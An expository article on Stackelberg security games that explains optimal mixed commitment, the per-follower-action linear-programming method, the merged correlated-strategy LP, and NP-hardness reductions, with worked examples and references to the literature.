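# Computing Stackelberg equilibria in non-zero-sum security games with mixed-integer programming

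## The commitment problem and its terms

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect every target, and an attacker who watches her routine before he strikes. A fixed routine would show him the gaps, so the defender draws each day's guard assignment at random, and her problem is to choose the odds. The attacker can learn those odds by watching for long enough, but he cannot predict the draw. Airport police, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used schedules that software produced in this way, according to *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018).

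The defender and attacker are opponents, but their payoffs are usually not exact opposites. An attacker may weigh the cost of an attack or its propaganda value, neither of which need matter much to the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the games used in real deployments are not zero-sum. Classical zero-sum theory can therefore give the defender a poor plan, and she needs other methods to find a good one.

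### Games, strategies and best responses

A two-player game in normal form is a table in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The chosen cell holds a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome. A single row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's pure strategies, and players judge it by its expected payoff. In a security game, each row is a complete assignment of guards and each column is a target to attack.

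A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other player does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when both players are using best responses to each other, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. A game is zero-sum if the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which means one side wins whatever the other loses. All other games are non-zero-sum, or general-sum.

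In the ordinary reading of the table both players choose at the same time. In the Stackelberg reading one of them, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other, the follower, learns what she has committed to and then responds. Write R(i, j) for the leader's payoff and C(i, j) for the follower's when she plays row i and he plays column j. If she commits to a mixed strategy x, which puts probability x(i) on row i, her expected payoff against column j is R(x, j) = Σ x(i) R(i, j), and his is C(x, j) = Σ x(i) C(i, j). His best responses form a set BR(x), which contains every column j for which C(x, j) is at least as large as C(x, k) for every other column k. The leader's problem is then:

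> maximise R(x, j) over all mixed strategies x and all columns j in BR(x)

The follower does not need to randomize. He knows x, and randomizing over columns gives him a weighted average of their payoffs, so some single column does at least as well.

### A game in which commitment pays

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the computational study of this problem in 2006 with *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, which uses a small example to show the value of commitment. The leader picks the row, and her payoff comes first in each cell.

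| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that the players move simultaneously. The leader gets more from U than from D whichever column the follower picks (2 rather than 1 against L, and 4 rather than 3 against R), so U strictly dominates D and she plays U. The follower anticipates this and plays L. (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2.

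If the leader commits to D, the follower prefers R, which gives him 1 rather than 0, and she gets 3. She gains by committing to a row that no sensible player would choose in the simultaneous game. This works only if the commitment is binding. If she merely announced D, she would do better to switch to U once the follower had settled on R, and a follower who expected this would play L.

The leader does even better by committing to a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability of U. The follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. In that range the leader expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises to 3.5 at p = 1/2. If p is above 1/2, the follower switches to L and the leader's payoff drops to 1 + p, which is at most 2. Her best commitment therefore plays a strictly dominated row half the time, which no Nash equilibrium strategy does.

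*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) carefully distinguishes committing to a lottery from holding a lottery over commitments. If the leader tossed a coin to choose between U and D and let the follower see the result before he moved, he would answer U with L and D with R. She would average 2.5, which is worse than committing to D. The follower must know the odds but not the outcome. Similarly, a randomized patrol schedule loses its value if the attacker can read today's roster.

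### Ties and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium

At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent because both columns give him a payoff of 1/2. The leader gets 3.5 if he picks R and only 1.5 if he picks L. If he picked L, she would want p just below 1/2. Her payoff would be 3.49 at p = 0.49 and 3.499 at p = 0.499, approaching 3.5 but never reaching it, so the problem would have no optimal solution.

The usual remedy is to assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. An optimal commitment for the leader, together with a best response chosen under this rule, is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). The formula above already contains the rule, since it maximises over j in BR(x) as well as over x. Under this rule an optimum always exists. For each column, the mixed strategies to which that column is a best response form a closed region, and the leader's payoff is linear on that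 region, so it reaches a maximum there. Since there are finitely many columns, the largest of these maxima is the leader's optimal payoff.

If the follower instead breaks ties against the leader, the solution is called a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, and it may not exist. Sinha and colleagues defend the optimistic assumption that an enemy breaks ties in the leader's favour. They argue that in most cases she can move her strategy very slightly and make the follower strictly prefer the response she wants, as she does with 0.49 above. This change barely lowers her payoff, but it leaves her close to a point where a small misjudgement by the follower would lower it a lot.

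### Why a mixed commitment never hurts

Moving first is not always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must commit to a pure strategy and reveal it loses every round. If she can commit to playing each action with probability one third, she does as well as in simultaneous play.

In every two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in her favour. Kroer (2022) proves this in a few lines in *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*. If the leader commits to her strategy from the Nash equilibrium she likes best, every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is still a best response. Her equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives her that payoff or more. The follower will choose that action or one that is better for her. The optimal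 commitment gives her at least as much.

The argument depends on the tie-breaking rule, but the conclusion mostly holds without it. If ties can be broken either way, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that this interval is at least as good for her as the set of her Nash payoffs. In generic games, which have no exact coincidences among the payoffs, the interval is a single number. The paper also proves the same comparison for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

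In a zero-sum game, the leader gains no advantage by committing. The follower's best response is by definition the one that hurts the leader most, so her optimal commitment is her maximin strategy, the one whose worst case is least bad. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, that strategy also gives her the same payoff as a Nash equilibrium. When the payoffs are not exact opposites, these solutions can differ, and Kroer's inspection game shows by how much. An inspector leads, a potential cheater follows, and the inspector mainly wants to deter cheating.

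| | Cheat | Do not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Do not inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

With simultaneous moves, the only equilibrium has the inspector inspecting one time in ten and the other player cheating one time in five, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2. If she can commit, she still inspects one time in ten. Cheating then gives the other player, now the follower, an expected payoff of −9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0, the same as honesty. Under the SSE convention he stays honest, which raises her expected payoff to −0.1. In the simultaneous game he has to cheat sometimes because the inspector would otherwise stop inspecting, which commitment prevents her from doing.

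Maximin is a poor strategy for the leader here. It has her inspect every time, because that guarantees her −6 and any other strategy risks a lower payoff. A self-interested follower would then never cheat, and she would incur the inspection cost of 1 every time, ten times the expected cost of the optimal commitment. The game also has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader. Inspecting with probability one tenth would then fail to deter cheating, and any higher probability could be lowered slightly and still deter it.

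### When commitment is a fair model

The leader must be unable to back out, and the follower must know the leader's strategy. Security patrols nearly meet both conditions. The defender chooses patrols at random with the same probabilities each day, so an attacker who watches for weeks can estimate those probabilities without knowing tomorrow's patrol. Conitzer and Sandholm also gave the example of deployed software, which keeps playing the strategy written into it.

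The model fits less well where security measures are hard to see, as with undercover officers, or where surveillance costs so much that the attacker acts without it. A simultaneous game may describe such cases better. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games the defender does not have to choose between the two models. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every SSE strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so she can play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The guarantee fails without that condition, although in their experiments violations were very rare when the attacker could hit only one target and common when he could hit several at once.

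The two models also differ in what the players must know. To compute an SSE, the defender needs the attacker's payoffs, which she can only estimate. The attacker needs only her probabilities and his own payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium he must also reason about her payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider harder to justify in practice.

### The computational vocabulary

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising a linear function of several variables, subject to linear constraints, where the variables may take fractional values. Suppose an airport has a budget of 4 million for two checkpoints. The first costs 3 million and is worth 9 units of protection; the second costs 2 million and is worth 2. If a and b are the fractions built, the LP is to maximise 9a + 2b subject to 3a + 2b ≤ 4, with a and b between 0 and 1. The solution is a = 1 and b = 1/2, with value 10.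 Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that LPs are solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists generally treat such problems as tractable. Conitzer notes that the LP itself must also be of manageable size. This is difficult in security games, because ten guards can cover ten of a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, and each way is a row of the table.

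A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. The airport example needs this requirement because half a checkpoint is useless. The airport can then afford only one checkpoint, and the best plan is the first alone, worth 9. In Stackelberg problems, the whole-number variables typically record the follower's choice, since he either attacks a given target or does not. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives the LP relaxation. Its value, 10 in the example, is an upper bound on the value of any whole-number plan.

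Branch and bound uses such bounds to avoid trying every combination. It solves the relaxation, picks a variable with a fractional value, here b, and splits the problem in two. Setting b = 0 gives a = 1, a whole-number plan worth 9. Setting b = 1 leaves 2 million for the first checkpoint, enough for two thirds of it, so the relaxation has a value of 2 + 6 = 8. No whole-number plan on that branch can be worth more than 8, and the search has already found one worth 9, so it discards the branch. On large problems, the running time depends heavily on how early the bounds let the search discard branches. With loose bounds, the search may have to visit a number of branches that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

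Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however. Fortnow remarks that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work perfectly well on the problems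 people care about, and the use of MILPs for security games relies on that possibility.

### From rival firms to airport patrols

The model takes its name from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who introduced it in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) to study competing firms. In the standard example, one firm commits to a pure strategy by fixing its output before its rival does, and profits from going first. Von Stengel and Zamir analysed commitment to mixed strategies in a 2004 report and extended the theory in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010).

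In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the optimal commitment in a two-player normal-form game can be computed in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each follower action. The problem becomes NP-hard when there are several possible follower types. Security applications involve this harder case because a defender seldom knows which type of attacker she faces. In 2008, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues presented an exact algorithm for it in *Playing games for security*, using a mixed-integer linear program.

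By then the first system, ARMOR, had been randomising checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. IRIS followed in 2009, scheduling US air marshals on flights, and later systems planned Coast Guard patrols in Boston and New York and anti-poaching patrols in Uganda. The games grew quickly. By 2018, Sinha and colleagues reported, the defender in a game for screening US airline passengers had more than 10³³ pure strategies. The theory has also expanded. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome.

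## Solving small games with one linear program per follower action

The leader's payoff jumps wherever the follower changes his response, which makes her problem awkward to solve directly. In the 2x2 game with rows U and D, let q be the probability that she plays D. As q rises from 0 to 1/2, her payoff falls from 2 towards 1.5. At q = 1/2, the follower switches from L to R and her payoff jumps to 3.5, then falls to 3 as q rises to 1. A method that starts at q = 0 and looks for small improvements finds none, so it stops with a payoff of 2.

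Trying every mixed strategy on a grid is no better. Conitzer notes that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of rows. With ten rows and probabilities in whole percentages, the grid has more than four trillion points, and the best commitment may still fall between them.

### The algorithm

Conitzer and Sandholm avoid both difficulties by fixing the follower's response first. For each column t, the leader looks for her best mixed strategy among those to which t is a best response. With the payoffs R and C defined earlier, and all sums running over the rows i, this is a linear program:

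> maximise Σ x(i) R(i, t)
>
> subject to Σ x(i) C(i, t) ≥ Σ x(i) C(i, k) for every other column k,
>
> Σ x(i) = 1, and x(i) ≥ 0 for every row i

The payoffs are known and only the probabilities x(i) vary, so the objective and constraints are linear. After solving the LP for every column, the leader keeps the solution with the highest value. In a security game, the LP for target t finds the best lottery over guard assignments among the lotteries that make t the attacker's favourite target.

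A game with m rows and n columns needs n such LPs, each with m variables and n − 1 best-response constraints. Each LP takes polynomial time to solve, so the whole method runs in polynomial time. This result is Theorem 2 of Conitzer and Sandholm's paper.

The 2x2 game needs two LPs. In the LP for L, the follower expects 1 − q from L and q from R, so the constraint is 1 − q ≥ q, or q ≤ 1/2. The leader maximises 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q, which gives q = 0 and a value of 2. In the LP for R, the constraint is reversed to q ≥ 1/2, and she maximises 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q, which gives q = 1/2 and a value of 3.5. She keeps the second solution because its value is higher, and it matches the commitment found earlier by direct reasoning.

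### Why the method is correct

Let V be the leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. None of the LPs can have a value above V, because any solution of the LP for t is a mixed strategy x to which t is a best response, and the equilibrium is the leader's best choice among all such pairs (x, t).

At least one LP also reaches V. Let x* be an optimal commitment and t* the follower's corresponding response. Since t* is a best response to x*, x* satisfies every constraint of the LP for t* and gives the leader V there. The largest of the n values is therefore exactly V.

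Ties between the follower's best responses don't affect the result. If the LP for t has the highest value and x is its solution, no other best response to x can be better for the leader, because that response's own LP would then have a higher value.

Some of the LPs may have no feasible solution. Suppose the 2x2 game has a third column, M, that gives the follower 0.4 in either row. The LP for M requires 0.4 ≥ 1 − q and 0.4 ≥ q, so q would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. M is never a best response, because L or R always gives the follower at least 0.5. The leader can ignore M, even if it would give her a payoff of 100, because she cannot make the follower choose it. In general, an LP is infeasible exactly when its column is not a best response to any mixed strategy of the leader. At least one LP is always feasible, because whatever the leader plays, some column gives the follower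 his highest payoff, and her strategy is feasible in the LP for that column.

### Where the optimum lies

The strategies allowed by each LP form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some optimal commitment is a corner of one of these regions. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses this fact to prove that, for fixed follower payoffs, almost every choice of leader payoffs gives a unique optimal commitment.

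Counting constraints shows that if the leader mixes k rows at such a corner, at least k − 1 of the best-response constraints hold with equality, so the follower is indifferent among at least k columns. In the 2x2 game, she mixes two rows and he is indifferent between two columns. A mixed commitment at a corner therefore always depends on the tie-breaking rule.

It also follows that the leader never needs to mix more rows than the follower has columns. With ten guards and a hundred targets, some optimal lottery uses at most a hundred of the roughly 17 trillion possible assignments, but finding those assignments is difficult.

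### As hard as linear programming

Theorem 3 of Conitzer and Sandholm implies that a method that avoids linear programming could not do much better, because every feasible LP whose variables form a probability vector can be written as a commitment problem.

Suppose the LP maximises Σ c(i) x(i) subject to constraints Σ a(k, i) x(i) ≤ b(k). The game has a row for each variable, a column for each constraint and one extra column called Accept. In row i, Accept gives the follower 0 and the leader c(i). The column for constraint k gives the follower a(k, i) − b(k), so his expected payoff from it is positive exactly when x violates that constraint. Every constraint column gives the leader less than the smallest c(i). If x satisfies all the constraints, the follower chooses Accept and the leader gets the value of the LP's objective. If x violates any of them, he chooses a constraint column and she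 gets less than any feasible x would give her. Her best commitment is therefore a solution of the LP.

For example, take the LP that maximises 2x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1, 5x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 and 7x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 2, with both variables non-negative. It becomes this game:

| | Accept | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 5 |
| x₂ | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −4 |

The leader wants as much weight as possible on the top row. At x₁ = 1/3 and x₂ = 2/3, the follower expects 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 from the column for constraint 1 and 5/3 − 8/3 = −1 from the column for constraint 2. He is willing to accept, which gives her 4/3. If she put any more weight on the top row, the column for constraint 1 would give him a positive payoff and she would get 0. The optimum is therefore (1/3, 2/3), as in the LP.

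Writing out the table takes very little computation, so an algorithm that found optimal commitments much faster than LP solvers run would also give a much faster way to solve linear programs of this form. A similar connection was already known for zero-sum games. George Dantzig showed in 1951 that solving them is computationally equivalent to linear programming, except for a gap in his reduction. Conitzer notes that Ilan Adler filled this gap in 2013.

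Because this method solves one LP per follower action, better guarantees for LP algorithms also apply to computing commitments. Khachiyan's 1979 guarantee allows the number of steps to grow with the number of digits in the payoffs. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations must depend only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Korzhyk noted in *Security Games* (2013) that nobody knew whether such an algorithm existed for LPs, or therefore whether his LP-based methods could be strongly polynomial. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) settled only some special cases. OpenAI solved it the next month, as Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Optimal commitments in two-player normal-form games can therefore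 now be computed in strongly polynomial time.

OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Some polytopes have pairs of corners that no path of polynomial length along the edges connects. The simplex method, a standard way to solve LPs, moves from corner to corner along edges, so no rule for choosing the next edge can make it polynomial in the worst case. Neither result makes any particular game faster to solve with existing software.

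### A leader with several types

The per-action method also works when the leader has private information. Suppose she has several possible types, each with its own payoffs, and the follower knows only the probability π(θ) of each type θ. For example, a defender's inspection costs might vary from day to day in ways the attacker cannot see. The leader commits to one mixed strategy for each type, and the follower responds to the average of these strategies, weighted by the type probabilities.

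Theorem 8 of Conitzer and Sandholm states that the optimal commitment is still computable in polynomial time if the follower has a single type. The LP for column t now has a variable x(θ, i) for each type and row:

> maximise Σ π(θ) x(θ, i) R(θ, i, t)
>
> subject to Σ π(θ) x(θ, i) C(i, t) ≥ Σ π(θ) x(θ, i) C(i, k) for every other column k,
>
> with non-negative probabilities that sum to 1 for each type

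Here the sums in the first two lines run over both types and rows. The same proof applies because there is still one follower with one response.

Suppose the leader in the 2x2 game has two equally likely types. Type A has the payoffs already given. Type B has the same payoffs against L, but against R she gets 5 from U and 1 from D. The follower plays R if the two types' probabilities of D average at least 1/2. Against R, switching from U to D lowers type A's payoff by 1 and type B's by 4, so in the optimal commitment type A always plays D and type B always plays U. The leader's expected payoff is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, compared with 3.25 if each type played U and D with equal probability. Neither type has to randomise, because the follower doesn't know which type he faces and so still expects D with probability 1/2.

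The method does not extend so easily to several follower types, the NP-hard case, because each type may respond differently to the same commitment.

### One program instead of many

The separate LPs for the columns can be merged into one, as Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed. The merged LP has a variable z(i, j) for every cell of the table, the joint probability of row i and column j:

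> maximise Σ z(i, j) R(i, j) over all cells
>
> subject to Σ z(i, j) C(i, j) ≥ Σ z(i, j) C(i, k) for every pair of columns j and k, summing over rows i,
>
> with all z(i, j) non-negative and summing to 1

The leader can carry out such a plan by drawing a cell (i, j) from the lottery, recommending column j to the follower and playing row i. The follower knows the lottery and hears the recommendation, so he can work out how likely each row is. The constraints make each recommendation worth following, and *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes them as a "no regret" condition on the follower.

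With one follower, recommendations give the leader no more power than an ordinary commitment. Let w(j) be the total probability of column j in some solution of the merged LP. If w(j) is positive, dividing that column's probabilities by w(j) gives a mixed strategy to which j is a best response, and this strategy is feasible in the separate LP for j. The value of the merged LP's solution is therefore an average, weighted by w(j), of values that the separate LPs can reach, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Conversely, any solution of a separate LP becomes a solution of the merged one if all other columns get probability zero. The two methods therefore have the same optimal value, and the merged LP always has an optimal solution that uses a single column.

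In the 2x2 game, the merged LP has four variables. Its constraints are z(U, L) ≥ z(D, L) and z(D, R) ≥ z(U, R), and the leader maximises 2z(U, L) + z(D, L) + 4z(U, R) + 3z(D, R). She earns at most 2 per unit of probability placed in column L and at most 3.5 per unit placed in column R, so the best solution puts probability 1/2 on each cell of column R.

When two columns are equally good for the leader, adding up the rows of the merged LP's solution can give her a suboptimal strategy. If her payoff at (U, L) were 3.5 instead of 2, the separate LPs for L and R would both have a value of 3.5. An optimal solution of the merged LP could then put 1/2 on (U, L) and 1/4 on each cell of column R. Adding up each row would give U with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4. The follower would respond with L, and the leader would get only 2.875. She should instead choose one column with positive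 probability and rescale its entries to sum to 1. The simplex method avoids this problem because it returns a corner of the feasible region, and every corner of the merged LP uses one column. An interior-point solver approaches the optimum through the inside of the region, so it may return a mixture of columns.

The same idea extends to games with uncertainty about the follower. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) rewrites such a game as a single LP and proves that this LP also has an optimal solution with only one non-zero block of variables.

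### The comparison with correlated equilibrium

The merged LP gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that a leader who commits optimally gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, both players must be willing to follow the mediator's recommendations. The conditions on the column player are exactly the constraints of the merged LP. The conditions on the row player, who is the leader, are additional constraints that do not apply once she has committed. Adding constraints cannot raise the maximum of an LP, so the best correlated equilibrium gives her no more than the optimal commitment.

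In the 2x2 game, a row player who cannot commit would never obey a recommendation to play D, because U always gives her a higher payoff. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (U, L), which gives her 2. Commitment removes the constraint on her own behaviour, and she gets 3.5.

With two or more followers, a leader can do better with recommendations than with an ordinary mixed commitment. Conitzer and Korzhyk give the example of a refuge manager who wants a lion to come into the open. The manager goes to one of two open places, the lion can go to either of them or hide, and a photographer can go to either or stay at home. The lion avoids company, and the photographer will go out only if she has a good enough chance of finding him. The manager's best plan is to choose her place by tossing a coin, privately send the lion to the other one and tell the photographer to stay at home. The photographer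 follows this recommendation because it doesn't help her find the lion. The size of the LP for such plans is still polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

### Which method to use

Conitzer and Korzhyk timed the two approaches on games from GAMUT, a program that generates test games. For each of 16 families, they generated 50 two-player games with 50 actions per player and solved them with CPLEX, a commercial solver. The merged LP was usually faster, often by a clear margin, and was slower only on random zero-sum games. They suggest that a solver given the whole problem at once can quickly rule out poor columns, whereas the per-action method solves every column to optimality. Both methods generally took only a fraction of a second.

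The merged LP did less well in their preliminary tests on larger games, and they suspected that its memory use was the cause. The sizes of the LPs make this plausible. For a 50x50 game, the merged LP has 2,500 variables and 2,450 best-response constraints, while each separate LP has 50 variables and 49 such constraints. For a 1,000x1,000 game, the best-response constraints contain about a billion coefficients in the merged LP and about a million in each separate LP.

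The timings may also be a poor guide to security games. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) proved that random games unusually favor the leader. If all payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the follower's response to each row gives the leader an independent random payoff, and she can commit to the row with the highest one. With 50 rows, this pure commitment gives her an average of 50/51, or about 0.98. She has much more to gain from mixing in realistic games.

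The merged LP is a good choice for a table with a few dozen actions on each side, particularly if the user wants to call the solver only once. It is also the core of some of the stronger mixed-integer programs for several attacker types. For larger tables, the per-action method is safer. It needs little memory, and its LPs are independent, so they can be divided among several computers. Conitzer and Korzhyk also propose stopping work on a column once a bound shows that the column cannot beat the best value so far.

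The per-action method also produces more information, as *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* points out, because it gives the leader's best mixed strategy for every response she could induce. In the inspection game described earlier, the LP for honesty has a value of −0.1 and the LP for cheating has a value of −9.6, but both have the same solution, inspecting one time in ten. By comparing them, the inspector can see that her payoff would be 9.5 lower if the other player broke the tie by cheating, and that inspecting slightly more often would protect her against this while reducing her payoff only a little.

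Neither method works when the table is too large to write down. Krever and colleagues describe a sequence of LPs as an efficient way to solve both normal-form games and security games in which each guard covers one target, but in the security games the LPs must use a more compact description than the full table. Korzhyk makes the same point about games whose normal form is exponentially larger than their natural description.

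Even where it is too slow for daily use, the per-action method is useful for checking other programs because it has no integer variables and its code and proof are short. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) used it to check a MILP for a game with several attacker types, each of which picks an ordered list of targets. The per-action method solved one LP for every combination of lists. In all 50 paired runs, the two optimal values agreed to within about one part in a million. With three types and lists of two targets, going from four targets to nine raised the per-action method's time from under 3 seconds to almost 10 minutes, while the MILP stayed below half a second on average.

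Such a test should compare the values of the solutions rather than the strategies, because security games often have many optimal strategies. Different lotteries over guard assignments can protect every target with the same probability. A program that handles mixing badly could still pass on games with random payoffs, where a pure commitment is already close to optimal. Small games with known mixed solutions, such as the 2x2 game with its value of 3.5, are more likely to expose the error. Including a column like M also tests whether the program can handle a response the follower will never choose.

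## Which versions of the problem are NP-hard

Solving one LP per follower response is practical only when there are few responses. If each follower type has ten actions, two types have 100 joint responses and ten types have ten billion. Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper established which variants of the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, depending on the number of players, which side has several types, and whether the leader may randomise.

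### The 2006 results

| Game | Pure commitment | Mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one type each | Polynomial | Polynomial, one LP per follower action |
| Three or more players, one type each | Polynomial | NP-hard (Theorem 4) |
| Two players, several follower types | Polynomial (Theorem 5) | NP-hard (Theorem 7) |
| Two players, several leader types | NP-hard (Theorem 6) | Polynomial, one LP per follower action (Theorem 8) |
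| Two players, several types on both sides | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the games with three players, the first commits, the second commits after seeing that, and the third responds to both.

The third and fourth rows of the table show opposite results. A leader who faces several follower types and must commit to a single action can try every action, find each type's best response to it, and average her payoffs. If she may randomise, she has infinitely many mixed strategies to choose from, and different types can change their best responses at different points.

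When the leader herself has several types, pure commitment means choosing one row for each type. With 10 types and 10 rows there are again ten billion plans, and she can't choose the rows separately because the follower responds to their average. Theorem 6 shows that finding the best plan is NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding K vertices that together touch every edge of a graph. In the reduction, the leader has K equally likely types and a row for each vertex. The follower can accept, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or name an edge. Naming an edge gives the leader 0, and gives him K/(K − 1) if her vertex is not on that edge and 0 if it is. He therefore accepts exactly when, for every edge, at least one of her K types plays a vertex on it.

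If K = 2 and the graph has four vertices, all joined to each other, any two vertices leave one edge untouched. Naming that edge gives the follower 2, so the leader gets 0 from every pure plan. If both types pick a vertex uniformly at random, each edge is missed half the time, and naming it gives the follower 2 × 1/2 = 1. He is then indifferent between naming an edge and accepting, he accepts, and the leader gets 1. Like building half a checkpoint in the airport example, randomising replaces a whole-number choice with a fractional one, which an LP can handle.

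### Why several follower types make the problem hard

Theorem 7 covers the case that matters most for security, mixed commitment against several follower types. It is NP-hard even if the leader has one type and the follower only two actions. The reduction is from independent set, which asks whether a graph has K vertices with no edge between any two of them. (This is the earlier problem of finding 300 mutual friends, with friends and strangers exchanged.)

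Suppose the graph has n vertices and e edges. The leader has a row for each vertex, and x(v) is the probability that she plays vertex v. The follower chooses between two actions, G and B. The leader gets 1 from G and 0 from B, whatever row she plays. The following payoffs for the follower make the reduction work:

| Follower type | Probability of the type | Payoff from G | Payoff from B | Plays G if |
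|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each vertex v | 1/(n(e + 1)) | K if she plays v, otherwise 0 | 1 | x(v) ≥ 1/K |
| One for each edge vw | 1/(e + 1) | 1 | K if she plays v or w, otherwise 0 | x(v) + x(w) ≤ 1/K |

The leader earns more from the vertex types the more vertices she plays with probability at least 1/K, but less from the edge types if she does this at both ends of an edge. She can reach a payoff of (e + K/n)/(e + 1) exactly when the graph has an independent set of size K.

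On the path a–b–c with K = 2, each of the two edge types has probability 1/3 and each of the three vertex types has probability 1/9. The threshold is (2 + 2/3)/3 = 8/9. The vertices a and c form an independent set, so the leader can play each with probability 1/2. The endpoints of each edge then have total probability 1/2, and both edge types are indifferent and play G. So do the types for a and c. Only the type for b plays B. The leader gets 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 8/9, which equals the threshold.

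Other lotteries do much worse. Playing a and b with probability 1/2 each puts too much weight on the edge between them, which lowers the payoff to 5/9. Playing all three vertices with probability 1/3 each puts too much weight on both edges and too little on each vertex for any vertex type, so the payoff is 0.

Conversely, suppose the leader reaches the threshold. Every edge type must then play G, because if one plays B she can get at most e/(e + 1), which is below the threshold. At least K vertex types must also play G, and each of their vertices must have probability at least 1/K. Since probabilities sum to 1, there are exactly K such vertices, each with probability exactly 1/K. No edge can join two of them, because its endpoints would have a total probability of 2/K and its type would play B, so the K vertices form an independent set.

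Adding the edge a–c to the path turns it into a triangle, which has no independent set of size 2. The threshold rises to 11/12, but the leader can now get at most 2/3, by playing any two vertices with probability 1/2 each. A fast algorithm for optimal commitments could therefore be used to determine quickly whether a graph has an independent set of a given size, even if the graph has thousands of vertices.

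### Three players

Theorem 4 holds even without uncertainty about types. Its proof uses balanced vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some set of exactly half of a graph's vertices touches every edge. The graph has n vertices, where n is even and greater than 2. Players 1 and 2 each pick a vertex. If player 3 accepts, everyone gets 1. Otherwise players 1 and 2 get 0, and player 3 names a vertex or an edge. He gets n/(n − 2) if he names a vertex that neither of them picked, or an edge that doesn't touch player 1's vertex. If he names any other vertex or edge, he gets 0.

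Player 3 accepts only if players 1 and 2 together pick every vertex with probability at least 2/n. They make only two picks, so they can meet this condition only if they never pick the same vertex. Because they draw independently, they must divide the vertices between them, with each player taking half and playing each vertex in that half with probability 2/n. Player 3 also requires player 1 to pick an endpoint of every edge with probability at least 2/n, so player 1's half must be a vertex cover, called a balanced cover because it contains exactly half of the vertices. Player 2 has the same payoffs as player 1 and will cooperate, but neither can get anything unless a balanced cover exists.

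The argument depends on players 1 and 2 drawing their vertices independently. If they could draw a random pair of different vertices together, they would pick each vertex with probability 2/n and player 1 would touch each edge with probability 2/n, so player 3 would accept on any graph. This is consistent with Conitzer and Korzhyk's result that a polynomial-size LP is enough to compute an optimal strategy for a leader who can send recommendations to several followers.

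### Approximate solutions are hard too

Theorem 7 doesn't rule out finding a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best one, which might be enough for a defender. On a graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges, with K = 40, a uniform lottery satisfies every edge type and gives the defender a payoff of at least 1,000/1,001. This is within about 0.1% of the optimum, so solving the hard part of the problem would barely improve her payoff.

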